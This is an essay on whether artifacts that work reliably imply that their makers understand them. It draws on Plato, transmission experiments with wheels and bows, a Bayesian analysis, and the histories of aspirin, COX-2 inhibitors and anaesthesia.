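# Does reliable functioning imply understanding? Artifacts that worked before they were explained

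## What does it mean for a thing to work reliably, and for someone to understand it?

People have often made artifacts, meaning things made or selected for a use, that worked dependably long before anyone could explain them. Some medicines and alloys have this history, and so do neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by a training process rather than on rules written by hand. The question is whether an artifact's reliable functioning implies that its makers understand why it works and, if they do not, how far others should rely on it. Engineers and doctors face this question whenever they decide what to put into use, and philosophers have argued over a version of it since antiquity.

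The classic example comes from Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC. Socrates asks Meno to compare two guides to the town of Larissa, one who knows the way and one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Both bring their party to Larissa, and Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that the man who knows will always find the way, while the man with the opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man will also always find it as long as his opinion is right. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than true opinion.

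Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a sculptor whose figures, according to legend, ran away unless tied down. He says true opinions are as useful as knowledge while they stay, but they do not stay long unless a person ties them down with "causal reasoning" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation), an account of why they are true. Some modern philosophers, the reliabilists, would instead judge whether the guide's opinion counts as knowledge by asking whether it came from a dependable source.

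The fastening makes no difference to the journey on an ordinary day. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) imagine that the traveller loses the trail. If he chose the road because Larissa lies to the north, he can keep walking north without it, but if he only knew which road to take, he has no way to correct his course. In a similar example about toolmaking, an apprentice watches adults wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip and supposes that the sinew holds the tip on. Its main purpose is to keep the shaft from splitting on impact. Her arrows could have been as good as her teachers' for as long as she had sinew. When she later has to work with other materials, she fits a copper ring, which holds the tip on but doesn't keep the shaft from splitting the first time the arrow hits something.

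### Reliability belongs to a thing and its conditions

Engineers define reliability more strictly than people do in everyday speech. In *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, Adams defines it as the probability that an item will perform its intended function without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. He considers a statement of reliability complete only if it specifies the probability, the function, the time and the conditions. His example is an aircraft navigation set with a probability of 0.9991 of operating as required for the next ten hours in flight. The operating conditions are the range of circumstances the claim covers, and *Reliability (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, includes the environment among them. Put simply, reliability is how often a thing does what it is meant to do under stated conditions.

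How reliable a thing is depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a shop has a spring balance with a dial that runs to 2 kilograms. In 1,000 weighings of goods below that limit, the balance is right to within 10 grams 995 times, so its reliability for this job is 99.5 percent. Then the shop starts selling 5-kilogram sacks. The pointer stops at 2 kilograms every time, so the balance's reliability for sacks is zero. If one weighing in five is of a sack, the overall success rate is just under 80 percent, and this rate depends on the share of sacks as well as on the balance.

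Length of use matters in the same way. Adams compares two products with the same average life of 100 hours. Product A fails at a constant rate, while product B's failures cluster around 100 hours, with a standard deviation of 40 hours. For a ten-hour job, A succeeds with probability 0.905 and B with probability 0.988. For a 200-hour job, the same formulas reverse the order, giving about 0.135 for A and 0.006 for B. So a buyer who knows only B's average life, or only that it nearly always completes a ten-hour job, knows very little about how it would do on a long one.

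### Four things a maker may have

The shopkeeper who has used the balance for years knows that it works from its track record, meaning its observed successes and failures in tests or in use. The toolmaker who built it knows how to make one, but he may know this only as a recipe that specifies the wire, the number of turns and the marks on the dial. Knowing why it works means knowing that the goods pull on the spring with a force equal to their weight and that the spring stretches in proportion to the force, so equal steps on the dial stand for equal steps in weight. Finally, a person may be able to predict how a change would affect the balance. With a spring twice as stiff, the pointer would move half as far, and on the Moon the balance would show about a sixth of what it shows on Earth.

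Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, made much the same distinction between people of experience, who know that a thing is so, and masters of an art, who also know the cause. To judge that a treatment helped Callias when he was ill, and helped Socrates too, is experience. To judge that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as phlegmatic people with burning fevers, is art. He took the ability to teach as a sign of knowledge. But medicine has since abandoned the theory of phlegmatic and bilious constitutions, so a physician of Aristotle's day could have had a treatment that worked and taught his pupils a false explanation of why it did.

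A thing's mechanism is the parts and processes inside it that produce its effect. A person can establish that something works without learning anything about its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomized trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery and leave its mechanism of action unknown. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a description of a mechanism needs. The original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but it did not specify the molecules responsible. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore counts it as only a sketch of a mechanism, while others hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. A system is opaque to a user or maker who cannot trace how it gets from input to output, so the balance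 may be opaque to the shopkeeper and clear to a physicist.

Someone can know why a thing happened without being able to say what would happen if conditions were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Bradford Skow's example of a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid, but has no idea how acid turns the paper red. Skow denies that this person understands. Stephen Grimm replies that this demand would rule out most everyday understanding, since people take themselves to understand why their eyes water over a chopped onion without knowing the chemistry. The stricter standard is the useful one for artifacts, because makers run out of materials and users take things to new places. By this standard, someone who understands an artifact knows enough about why it works to say what would happen if someone changed it or its conditions.

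### The what-if test

The philosopher James Woodward supplied a test for understanding. On his account, a causal explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. It states a general relation between cause and effect, gives the actual value of the cause, and lets a person work out how the effect would have differed if someone had set the cause to another value.

Asking what would have happened otherwise can expose a bad explanation even when it has a perfect track record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The regimen has never failed and never will, but he would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

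Answers come in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, take a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertilizer X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are constants and U stands for unknown sources of error. A gardener with this formula can say roughly how much taller the plant would have grown with more water. That answers a what-if question, and Hitchcock and Woodward accept the formula as an explanation, though a shallow one. The formula fails if the gardener applies most of the water on the last day of the season, or uses a high-pressure hose that damages the plant. A theory of the plant's physiology would presumably hold in many conditions where the formula fails, which makes it deeper.

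Understanding therefore has a range, as reliability does, and the two ranges can differ. The spring balance is reliable up to 2 kilograms. Hooke's law, F = −kX, relates the force F of a spring to its extension X through a constant k, and it too holds only up to a point, after which the spring breaks. Someone who knows this can explain why the balance has a stop and what would happen if the shopkeeper filed it off to make room for the sacks. Nobody could learn this from years of correct weighings below 2 kilograms.

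The test needs two refinements, one about how a person arrives at the answer and the other about which questions to ask. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2020 paper on what it takes to understand a machine-learning model, holds that true counterfactual reasoning is theoretical and rests on knowledge of how the model works. By that standard, someone who answers a what-if question by making the change and running the model again has gained an observation that may be useful, but not understanding. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that different types of understanding go with different sets of what-if questions, so a person might pass the test as a user of a device but fail it as the designer.

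People's sense of whether they understand something is a poor substitute for asking them to explain it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how pedals propel a bicycle, or how a helicopter gets its lift, when they are badly wrong.

### What philosophers of understanding dispute

Philosophers agree more on how people show understanding than on what it is. Henk de Regt treats it as an ability. According to *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025), his criterion is that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and draws on a theory intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. On this view, understanding depends partly on the scientists' skills and background.

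Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happens requires no special ability, only knowing that it happens, that the explaining facts are true, and how the two are linked. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, also treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, but one with a distinctive mental act of "grasping", which he later described as being able to anticipate how a change in one part of a structure would alter the others. Catherine Elgin, unlike both, concludes that understanding does not always require a true account, because scientists learn a great deal from strictly false idealizations such as the ideal gas law.

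Some of these accounts may be closer than they look. Khalifa argues in *Should Friends and Frenemies of Understanding be Friends?* (2023) that his account and de Regt's each repair a weakness in the other. The dispute over truth still matters for artifacts, because a maker with a false but serviceable theory might count as understanding for Elgin but would not for Khalifa. But probably none of the four would credit understanding to a maker who gets most of the what-if questions wrong.

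### The inference

Asking whether reliable functioning implies understanding can mean asking whether an artifact's makers understand it, or whether the artifact itself understands what it is doing. The answers are independent. The designers of a pocket calculator understand it thoroughly, but hardly anyone thinks the calculator understands arithmetic. Plato and Aristotle both touch on the performer's understanding. Plato has Socrates describe soothsayers who say many true things but know nothing of what they say, and Aristotle compares manual workers to lifeless things that "act without knowing what they do, as fire burns". Today this question comes up mostly about AI systems. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies de Regt's criteria first to scientists who work with AI and then to artificial scientists, and *The Illusion of What If* (2026) puts 220 what-if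 questions to language models.

For the makers, the inference runs like this:

1. The artifact has worked reliably under certain operating conditions.
2. An artifact works reliably under such conditions only if its makers understand why it works.
3. Therefore the makers understand why it works.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether the second premise is true, and a single reliable artifact that its makers did not understand would refute that premise. Few people would defend it in so strict a form. A weaker, more plausible version is that reliable artifacts are more likely to come from makers who understand them than from makers who do not. Reliability is then some evidence of understanding, and how strong it is depends on how often people without understanding make something equally reliable. If they do so just as often as people with understanding,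 even a long record of reliability is no evidence of understanding.

De Jong and De Haro come closest to defending the strict premise. They say that successful design and use of an artifact require and reflect technological understanding, which they define as the ability to recognise how someone can achieve a practical aim with the artifact. If that means only being able to get the result, the shopkeeper has it and the premise is close to true by definition, but someone who wants to know about the sacks learns little from the conclusion. They also require skill in anticipating the consequences of the artifact's operation in a given context. On this fuller reading, the premise is a factual claim about how people arrive at things that work, and historical cases can be evidence against it.

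Understanding does not guarantee reliability either. Aristotle observed that people with experience are more successful than people who have theory without experience. A physician who knows the general rule but not the patient in front of him frequently gets the treatment wrong, because he has to heal a particular person. Deeper explanations also don't always give better predictions. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, rules drawn straight from observation are often more accurate within their own domain than the field's deeper theories. Their example is economics, where the older institutional studies often described particular firms and markets more accurately than the modern theory of industrial organization does, though they explained much less.

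## How can trial and error produce something that works without anyone knowing why?

One common way to make a reliable artifact without understanding it is selective retention, which means trying variants, keeping those that do better and building on them. A bow maker might make a bow slightly longer than his last and test it. If it shoots better, he copies it for the next bow, and if not, he goes back to the old pattern. His apprentice then starts from the best pattern so far. They need to notice which bow shoots better, but they don't need to know why length matters. Engineers have since used computers to design circuits in the same way.

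Trial and error takes far fewer tries when partial successes can be kept. A combination lock with four dials of twelve positions has 12⁴ = 20,736 combinations. A thief who learns nothing until the lock opens will need over 10,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, he needs at most 48, because he can set one dial at a time. Few artifacts are like the clicking lock, because their parts affect one another. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution* (2026), give the example of adjusting a bowstring to make arrows fly faster, which may also add vibration and leave the bow worse overall.

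People seem better at keeping what works than at learning from what doesn't. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, had participants design virtual arrowheads, which could score up to about 1,000. In the second of three rounds, participants who could look at designs better than their own averaged 822, against 626 for those who worked alone. Those who could look only at worse designs averaged 638, not significantly better than working alone, although they spent as long looking. The worse designs did contain useful information, since simple computer programs doing the same task could sometimes benefit from them.

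One generation can pass on a recipe to the next without the reasons behind it. O'Madagain and Tomasello mention manioc, a root crop that people prepare in several steps without knowing why each is needed. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 paper on cultural transmission experiments, concludes that cumulative improvement requires only selective copying of successful solutions. But a recipe, like the correct opinion of Plato's guide, may stop being useful when conditions change. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025), chains of participants passed on messages about fishing. When conditions stayed the same, participants mostly told their successors which bait to use. When conditions changed between generations, they came to pass on which fish to aim for, which remained useful after the change. Only the chains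 in stable conditions improved over six generations.

### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether an artifact could improve over generations while its makers' understanding did not. In their experiment, run in Lille and published in 2019, French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes at right angles, each with a weight that could sit at any of twelve positions, so it had as many settings as the lock. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and the next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds before starting. Each student earned money for the next one's performance as well as their own.

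Two properties decide how fast the wheel goes. One is its moment of inertia, I, which measures how hard it is to set spinning. Each weight adds its mass times the square of its distance from the axle, so a weight twice as far out counts four times as much. For a balanced wheel that rolls without slipping, the speed v after a drop of height h is

v = √(2mgh / (m + I/r²))

where m is the wheel's mass, r the radius of the axle that rolls on the rails, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Bringing all the weights in therefore makes the wheel faster. The other property is the position of its centre of mass. If the wheel starts with more of its weight at the top and on the downhill side, the falling weight gives it a better start. But moving a weight outwards to get this effect also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheels are a compromise, with most of the weights close in and the top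 one further out.

The wheels improved quickly. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, their average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, out of a possible 154. The wheels took about 29 seconds to cover the metre of track in the first generation and about 25 in the fifth.

After their trials, the students said which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. These are what-if questions of the kind Woodward's account requires. First-generation students averaged 4.60 correct answers out of ten, and fifth-generation students 4.47. Random guessing among the three answers would average 3.3.

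Derex told Scientific American that the students "had no clue about why it works", which slightly overstates his findings. The students did better than chance, so they probably understood something. But those at the end of the chains had much faster wheels than those at the start and understood them no better, so a wheel's speed was not a good measure of its maker's understanding.

### What a theory does to the next person

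In a second arm, with another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory of the wheel, in fewer than 340 characters, for the next student. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the first arm. Understanding again barely changed, although students in the last generation did slightly better when they had inherited a theory.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 read only about inertia, 17 only about the centre of mass, 6 about both, and 18 about neither. Students who read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they seldom saw how an unbalanced wheel behaved. They scored higher on the inertia questions, and lower on the centre-of-mass questions, than students who received no theory. Those who read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The narrower range of trials probably explains much of this, since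 students with no theory who built only balanced wheels also did poorly on the centre-of-mass questions.

In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues followed this up with 200 people and the same kind of wheel. They gave four groups of 40 different theories: a correct one, one that covered only inertia, one that covered only centre of mass, and a misleading one. A fifth group received no theory. After five trials with the wheel, 45 percent of the people given the correct theory could write it down, and nobody in the group without a theory could. But 30 percent of the people given the misleading theory wrote that one down, though nobody without a theory came up with it. All the groups tried about the same number of different settings, but the theory changed which settings they tried.

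Even the group with the misleading theory made faster wheels as their trials went on. A maker can therefore hold and teach a false explanation while getting better results. Engineers can get stuck in a similar way. Derex and colleagues describe how designers of early aircraft gas turbines attached the blades too near the inner end of the airfoil, the part of the blade in the hot gas. Heat passed into the disc that carried the blades, so the designers had to make the disc from a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to solve the problem by moving the attachment point further from the airfoil.

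An attractive idea can keep selective retention from improving a solution. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units each. Colour had no effect on the harvest, so the best policy was to give each plant one blue nutrient. When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points from one generation of participants to the next. When the plants were coloured, people liked to match the nutrient to the plant, or to mix blue and red for a purple one, and scores did not rise significantly. They still copied success, choosing the highest scorer of three predecessors 78 percent of the time. But only 52 percent of the solutions they tried were unique, compared with 78 percent for the grey plants, so there were fewer different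 solutions to select from.

The matching policy also worked fairly well. It cost about five times as much as the best policy, but it fed every plant and would average about 700 points under the experiment's scoring rule, compared with the best policy's 774. The waste was hard to see because luck with the harvest could change a fully fed field's score by up to 360 points. People who believed purple plants needed red and blue food therefore had good results to support their belief.

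### What the critics found

François Osiurak thought the wheel experiment's test of understanding was flawed. "No difference" was one of three possible answers to each of the ten questions, but it was never correct. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he argues that students may have expected each answer to be right equally often, and so have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. He and his colleagues rebuilt the wheel, dropped that option, wrote two tests of 24 questions each, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

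A bad answer option would lower scores in every generation and so could hide a modest rise, but it is probably not the whole explanation. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the task again in Gothenburg with 90 people. They kept the ten original pairs of wheels but dropped the "no difference" option, as Osiurak had. Scores rose only slightly over generations, and people with faster wheels did not score higher.

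The results for the written theories were different. The Gothenburg team marked each theory from 0 to 4 for how well it covered the two properties. The marks rose over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people who had been trained to build wheels to compare them instead. The objection is reasonable, since a builder may know which way to move a weight without being able to rank two unfamiliar designs. But everyone after the first generation had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement may have come from copying. And if understanding means being able to predict the effect of a change, picking the faster of two wheels tests it more directly than writing a good theory does.

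Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the task shows much about how early humans developed their tools. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and some were surprised to learn that a real wheel was in front of them. This matters a good deal for a theory of prehistory, but less for whether performance can improve without understanding, because one clear case is enough to show that it can.

Olivier Morin, a researcher then at a Max Planck Institute in Jena, praised the original study but told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random". The students had avoided settings that would have reduced both the wheel's acceleration and its speed. Derex and his colleagues had noticed this too, and thought that good intuitions had sped up the search. So imperfect understanding may have helped the students throughout, even if it did not grow.

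In the first experiment of the 2026 study by Saral and colleagues that gave the bowstring example, 450 people worked in chains of five under three conditions. One group saw a digital wheel. Another saw only four abstract sliders, with the same payoffs that the wheel would have produced. The third had the same sliders, but the experimenters had shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings, so there was nothing to understand. Each setting kept its payoff from one try to the next, but that payoff gave no clue about those of neighbouring settings.

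Payoffs rose in all three conditions. With the shuffled payoffs, the gain was about 1.3 pence per generation, which could only have come from lucky finds that people kept and passed on. Payoffs were about 11 pence higher when there was a pattern to find, but partly because beginners like symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. In a second experiment, with another 450 people, the weights were unequal and the goal was the slowest wheel that would still get down the track, which removed the advantage of symmetry. Payoffs rose again in every condition, by about 1 penny per generation with the shuffled payoffs, and the advantage of having a pattern to find fell to about 4 pence. In both experiments, people who could watch the wheel did no better than people who saw only sliders.

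Morin was therefore right that thinking helps. In the second experiment, it helped as much as about four generations of blind selection, and most of the advantage appeared early in the chains. But the chains with nothing to understand also improved, so improvement does not require understanding.

### The Hadza bow makers

Students with an unfamiliar wheel are very different from craftsmen who depend on their tools. In a 2021 study, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood examined the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, over 95 percent of Hadza men own a bow, and bow hunting provides most of the group's meat. Boys as young as three begin making their own bows. Harris calls the Hadza bow an elegant solution to an exceptionally complex problem, since it can kill a wide range of prey in a variety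 of environments.

The researchers interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how small modifications would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the bow, and compared the answers with engineering research. For example, they asked whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow had a higher draw weight (the force needed to pull the string) or a greater brace height (the distance between the string and the inside of the bow). Other things being equal, a higher draw weight makes the arrow faster because the bow stores more energy, and a greater brace height makes it slower because the string pushes the arrow over a shorter distance.

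The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs and got others wrong. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and the researchers found no evidence that a few experts knew much more than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than attempts to improve performance. Interviews may miss practical knowledge that a craftsman cannot put into words, but a lifetime of making and using bows had apparently not taught these men how all the parts of the design worked. Harris does not think the results rule out a role for causal knowledge, since some features of the bows and arrows seemed more likely to depend on it than others.

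### How much a success counts as evidence

Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how far a success should change anyone's mind. Let U be the claim that the makers understand their artifact, and W the observation that it works. Then

P(U | W) / P(not U | W) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(W | U) / P(W | not U)]

The left side is the odds that the makers understand the artifact, given that it works. The first term on the right is the odds before an observer learns that it works. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the artifact works if its makers understand it, divided by the probability that it works if they don't.

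Suppose a maker who understands bows has a 90 percent chance of making a good one on each attempt, and a maker who does not has a 10 percent chance. If each makes one bow, the likelihood ratio for a good bow is 0.9/0.1 = 9. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of maker were equally common should now be 90 percent sure that the maker of a good bow understands it.

Suppose both kinds of maker try n variants, discard the failures and show the observer only a bow that works. The chance that at least one variant works is 1 − 0.1ⁿ for a maker with understanding and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for a maker without it.

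| Variants tried | Chance of success with understanding | Chance of success without | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 50% |

Once a maker has tried 50 variants, a good bow is almost no evidence for or against his understanding why it works. An observer with other reasons to think he understands can go on thinking so. The calculation assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. With selective retention, each attempt builds on the best one so far, so makers without understanding should catch up sooner with those who have it.

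The observer could learn a lot from the discarded bows. If the first attempt worked, the ratio is 9, however many more the maker was prepared to try. If the first failed and the second worked, it is (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 × 0.1) = 1. If two failed before the third worked, it is 1/9, and the observer should lean against understanding. This assumes that neither maker learns from failure, which underrates the one with understanding, but a long run of failures is still evidence against understanding.

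Other people's attempts count as well. A Hadza boy who copies his father's bow may make a good one early on because he benefits from every variant that earlier bow makers tried and dropped. How common understanding was to begin with also matters. If 10 people who understand bows and 1,000 who don't each make one, about 9 of the first group and 100 of the second will succeed. The likelihood ratio is still 9, but fewer than one in ten of the successful makers understands the bow. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a related argument about selection to explain why current scientific theories succeed.

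The rarer success is without understanding, the more attempts it takes before a success stops being evidence of understanding. If a person with understanding succeeds 90 percent of the time and a person without it has one chance in a thousand, success on the first attempt is 900 times as likely for the person who understands. After about 2,300 independent attempts, the person without understanding also has a 90 percent chance of having succeeded at least once. That is a lot of bows for one person to carve, but a computer can easily run that many trials, and a whole people can make that many bows over several centuries.

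Success is therefore strong evidence of understanding when a design is new, has no close relatives to copy, and works at the first attempt. In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered stage. Engineers had tested the parts, but they could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the air is thicker and gravity stronger. People who did not understand the problem would have had almost no chance of succeeding. Even if those who did understand it had only an even chance, the ratio of the two chances, called the likelihood ratio, would be very large. The engineers had also tried many variants in simulation, but those trials weaken the evidence much less than failed landings on Mars would have, because a simulation is a good guide to a real landing only if someone has got the relevant physics right.

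## What do medicines with unknown mechanisms show?

Drug makers have often tried a substance, kept it if patients improved, and looked for the reason afterwards. This is closer to how the Hadza make bows than to how engineers landed Curiosity. Medicines make good test cases because a clinical trial can measure how well a drug works even if no one knows why.

### Aspirin

In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, told the Royal Society that he had given powdered willow bark to about fifty people with fevers and that it had nearly always worked. Its bitter taste had reminded him of Peruvian bark, which doctors already used against malaria. He also reasoned that remedies often lie close to the causes of a disease, and that willows grow in damp places, where such fevers were common. Chemists later traced the effect to salicin, a compound in the bark, and made related drugs called salicylates.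 In 1897 Felix Hoffmann of the German company Bayer produced a pure form of one of them, acetylsalicylic acid, which Bayer began selling as aspirin in 1899. For the next seven decades doctors gave it for pain, fever and inflammation without knowing how it worked.

John Vane, a pharmacologist at the Royal College of Surgeons in London, found the main part of the answer in 1971. He suspected that aspirin stopped tissues from making prostaglandins, hormone-like compounds that promote pain, fever and inflammation. He ground up guinea-pig lungs and added arachidonic acid, the raw material for prostaglandins. He then measured the prostaglandin output using strips of rat stomach and colon, which contract when prostaglandins reach them. Aspirin reduced the output, and more aspirin reduced it further. Indomethacin, a stronger anti-inflammatory drug, reduced it more than aspirin did, and sodium salicylate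 reduced it less. But salicylate works about as well as aspirin against inflammation in patients, so blocking prostaglandins may not be the whole explanation.

Biochemists soon found that aspirin attaches part of itself to cyclooxygenase (COX), the enzyme that starts the production of prostaglandins, and permanently disables it. Most cells can make more of the enzyme, but platelets, the blood cells that form clots, have no nucleus and cannot. One small dose therefore weakens a platelet's ability to clot for the rest of its roughly ten-day life.

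This explained something that Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, had noticed in the 1940s. His patients bled heavily after tonsil operations if they chewed a lot of aspirin gum. He began giving aspirin to middle-aged men to prevent heart attacks, and in 1950 he reported that none of about 400 had had a heart attack. He had no comparison group, and few doctors took notice. Vane's discovery gave researchers a reason to test the idea properly and, once they understood platelets, to expect that a small daily dose would be enough.

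In the early 1990s biologists discovered a second form of the enzyme. COX-1 seemed to work all the time and to help protect the stomach lining, while COX-2 appeared mainly in inflamed tissue. Older drugs blocked both. Drug companies could now use the theory to predict that a drug that blocked only COX-2 would relieve pain and cause fewer stomach ulcers. US regulators approved the first two such drugs, celecoxib and rofecoxib, in 1998 and 1999.

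The prediction about the stomach was correct. In a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, those taking rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach or upper-gut events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 for those taking the older drug naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. Merck, which made rofecoxib, suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. In a later trial of 2,586 people, 46 of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, against 26 of those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

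The likely reason is that COX-2 also helps blood vessels make prostacyclin, which keeps platelets from clumping. A drug that blocks only COX-2 reduces prostacyclin but leaves platelets free to make thromboxane, which promotes clumping. Vane's own group had discovered prostacyclin in 1976, and in 1999 Garret FitzGerald's group reported that celecoxib reduced its production in healthy volunteers, so there was a warning before the trial results. The outcome also varied within the class. Celecoxib is still on sale, and in a 2016 trial of about 24,000 patients, moderate doses caused no more heart attacks and strokes than ibuprofen or naproxen. Vane's explanation was good enough to design a drug that spared the stomach, but predicting the drug's effect on the heart required knowing what else COX-2 did.

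### General anaesthesia

Anaesthetists have waited longer for an explanation and still don't have a complete one. William Morton demonstrated surgery under ether in Boston in 1846. Within a year, the German researchers Ernst von Bibra and Emil Harless reported that animals under ether had less fat in their brains and more in their livers, and concluded that ether dissolved fat out of the brain. Fat was the natural place to look because chemists had spent decades extracting and naming the brain's fats, as Perkins-McVey (2026) explains in *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia*.

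Hans Meyer in 1899 and Charles Overton in 1901 put the link with fat on a firmer footing. Working independently, they found the lowest concentration of each substance that would stop tadpoles from moving, and compared it with how readily the substance dissolved in olive oil rather than water. Substances that dissolved better in oil worked at lower concentrations. For anaesthetic gases, the modern version of the rule is

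MAC × λ ≈ constant

MAC, the minimum alveolar concentration, is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon makes a cut. The oil/gas partition coefficient, λ, is the concentration of the gas in oil divided by its concentration in the air above the oil. Approximate textbook values show how well the rule works:

| Anaesthetic | MAC (% of one atmosphere) | λ | MAC × λ (atmospheres) |
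|---|---|---|---|
| Methoxyflurane | 0.16 | 970 | 1.6 |
| Halothane | 0.75 | 224 | 1.7 |
| Isoflurane | 1.15 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Sevoflurane | 2.0 | 47 | 0.9 |
| Nitrous oxide | 104 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Patients need 650 times as much nitrous oxide as methoxyflurane, but the product in the last column varies less than twofold. A chemist can use the rule to answer a what-if question, estimating the dose of a new gas from its solubility in olive oil. Most researchers also took the rule as evidence that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells and disturbing them.

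Some findings didn't fit the membrane theory. Alcohols with longer carbon chains dissolve better in oil, but beyond about twelve carbons they stop working as anaesthetics. Chemists have also made compounds that dissolve well in oil and so should anaesthetise animals, but don't. Warming a membrane by about one degree disturbs it roughly as much as a surgical dose of anaesthetic does, yet people with a fever stay awake.

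In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the correlation could arise without membranes. They used purified, fat-free luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. A wide range of anaesthetics halved its activity at nearly the same concentrations that anaesthetise animals, even though the strongest was about 100,000 times as potent as the weakest. The anaesthetics were competing with luciferin, the molecule the enzyme normally acts on, for the same pocket in the protein. A pocket with an oily lining attracts the same substances as olive oil, so the rule that had supported the fat theory for eight decades fitted a protein theory equally well. People have no luciferase, so the experiment could not identify the protein that anaesthetics act on in the brain.

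Researchers then turned to the GABA-A receptor. When GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, binds to this receptor, a channel opens, chloride ions usually flow into the nerve cell, and the cell becomes less likely to fire. Propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, strengthens this effect. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues bred mice with a single changed amino acid in one part of the receptor. Propofol and another anaesthetic, etomidate, no longer stopped these mice from pulling back a pinched foot. The drugs could still make the mice unable to turn over from their backs, but for a shorter time. Being unable to turn over is the usual sign of unconsciousness in a mouse.

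In *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026) argue that no single target explains anaesthesia. They combined 310 laboratory studies of how anaesthetics affect different receptors and channels, and compared the concentrations that produce half the maximum effect. Propofol reached this level at 5.44 micromolar on a common form of the GABA-A receptor, but at only 4.19 on HCN1, a channel that affects how nerve cells fire, and 3.13 on one type of nicotinic receptor, which responds to the messenger acetylcholine. If doctors named drugs after their most sensitive target, propofol would be "anticholinergic". Etomidate fitted the "GABAergic" label better because it was most potent at the GABA-A receptor.

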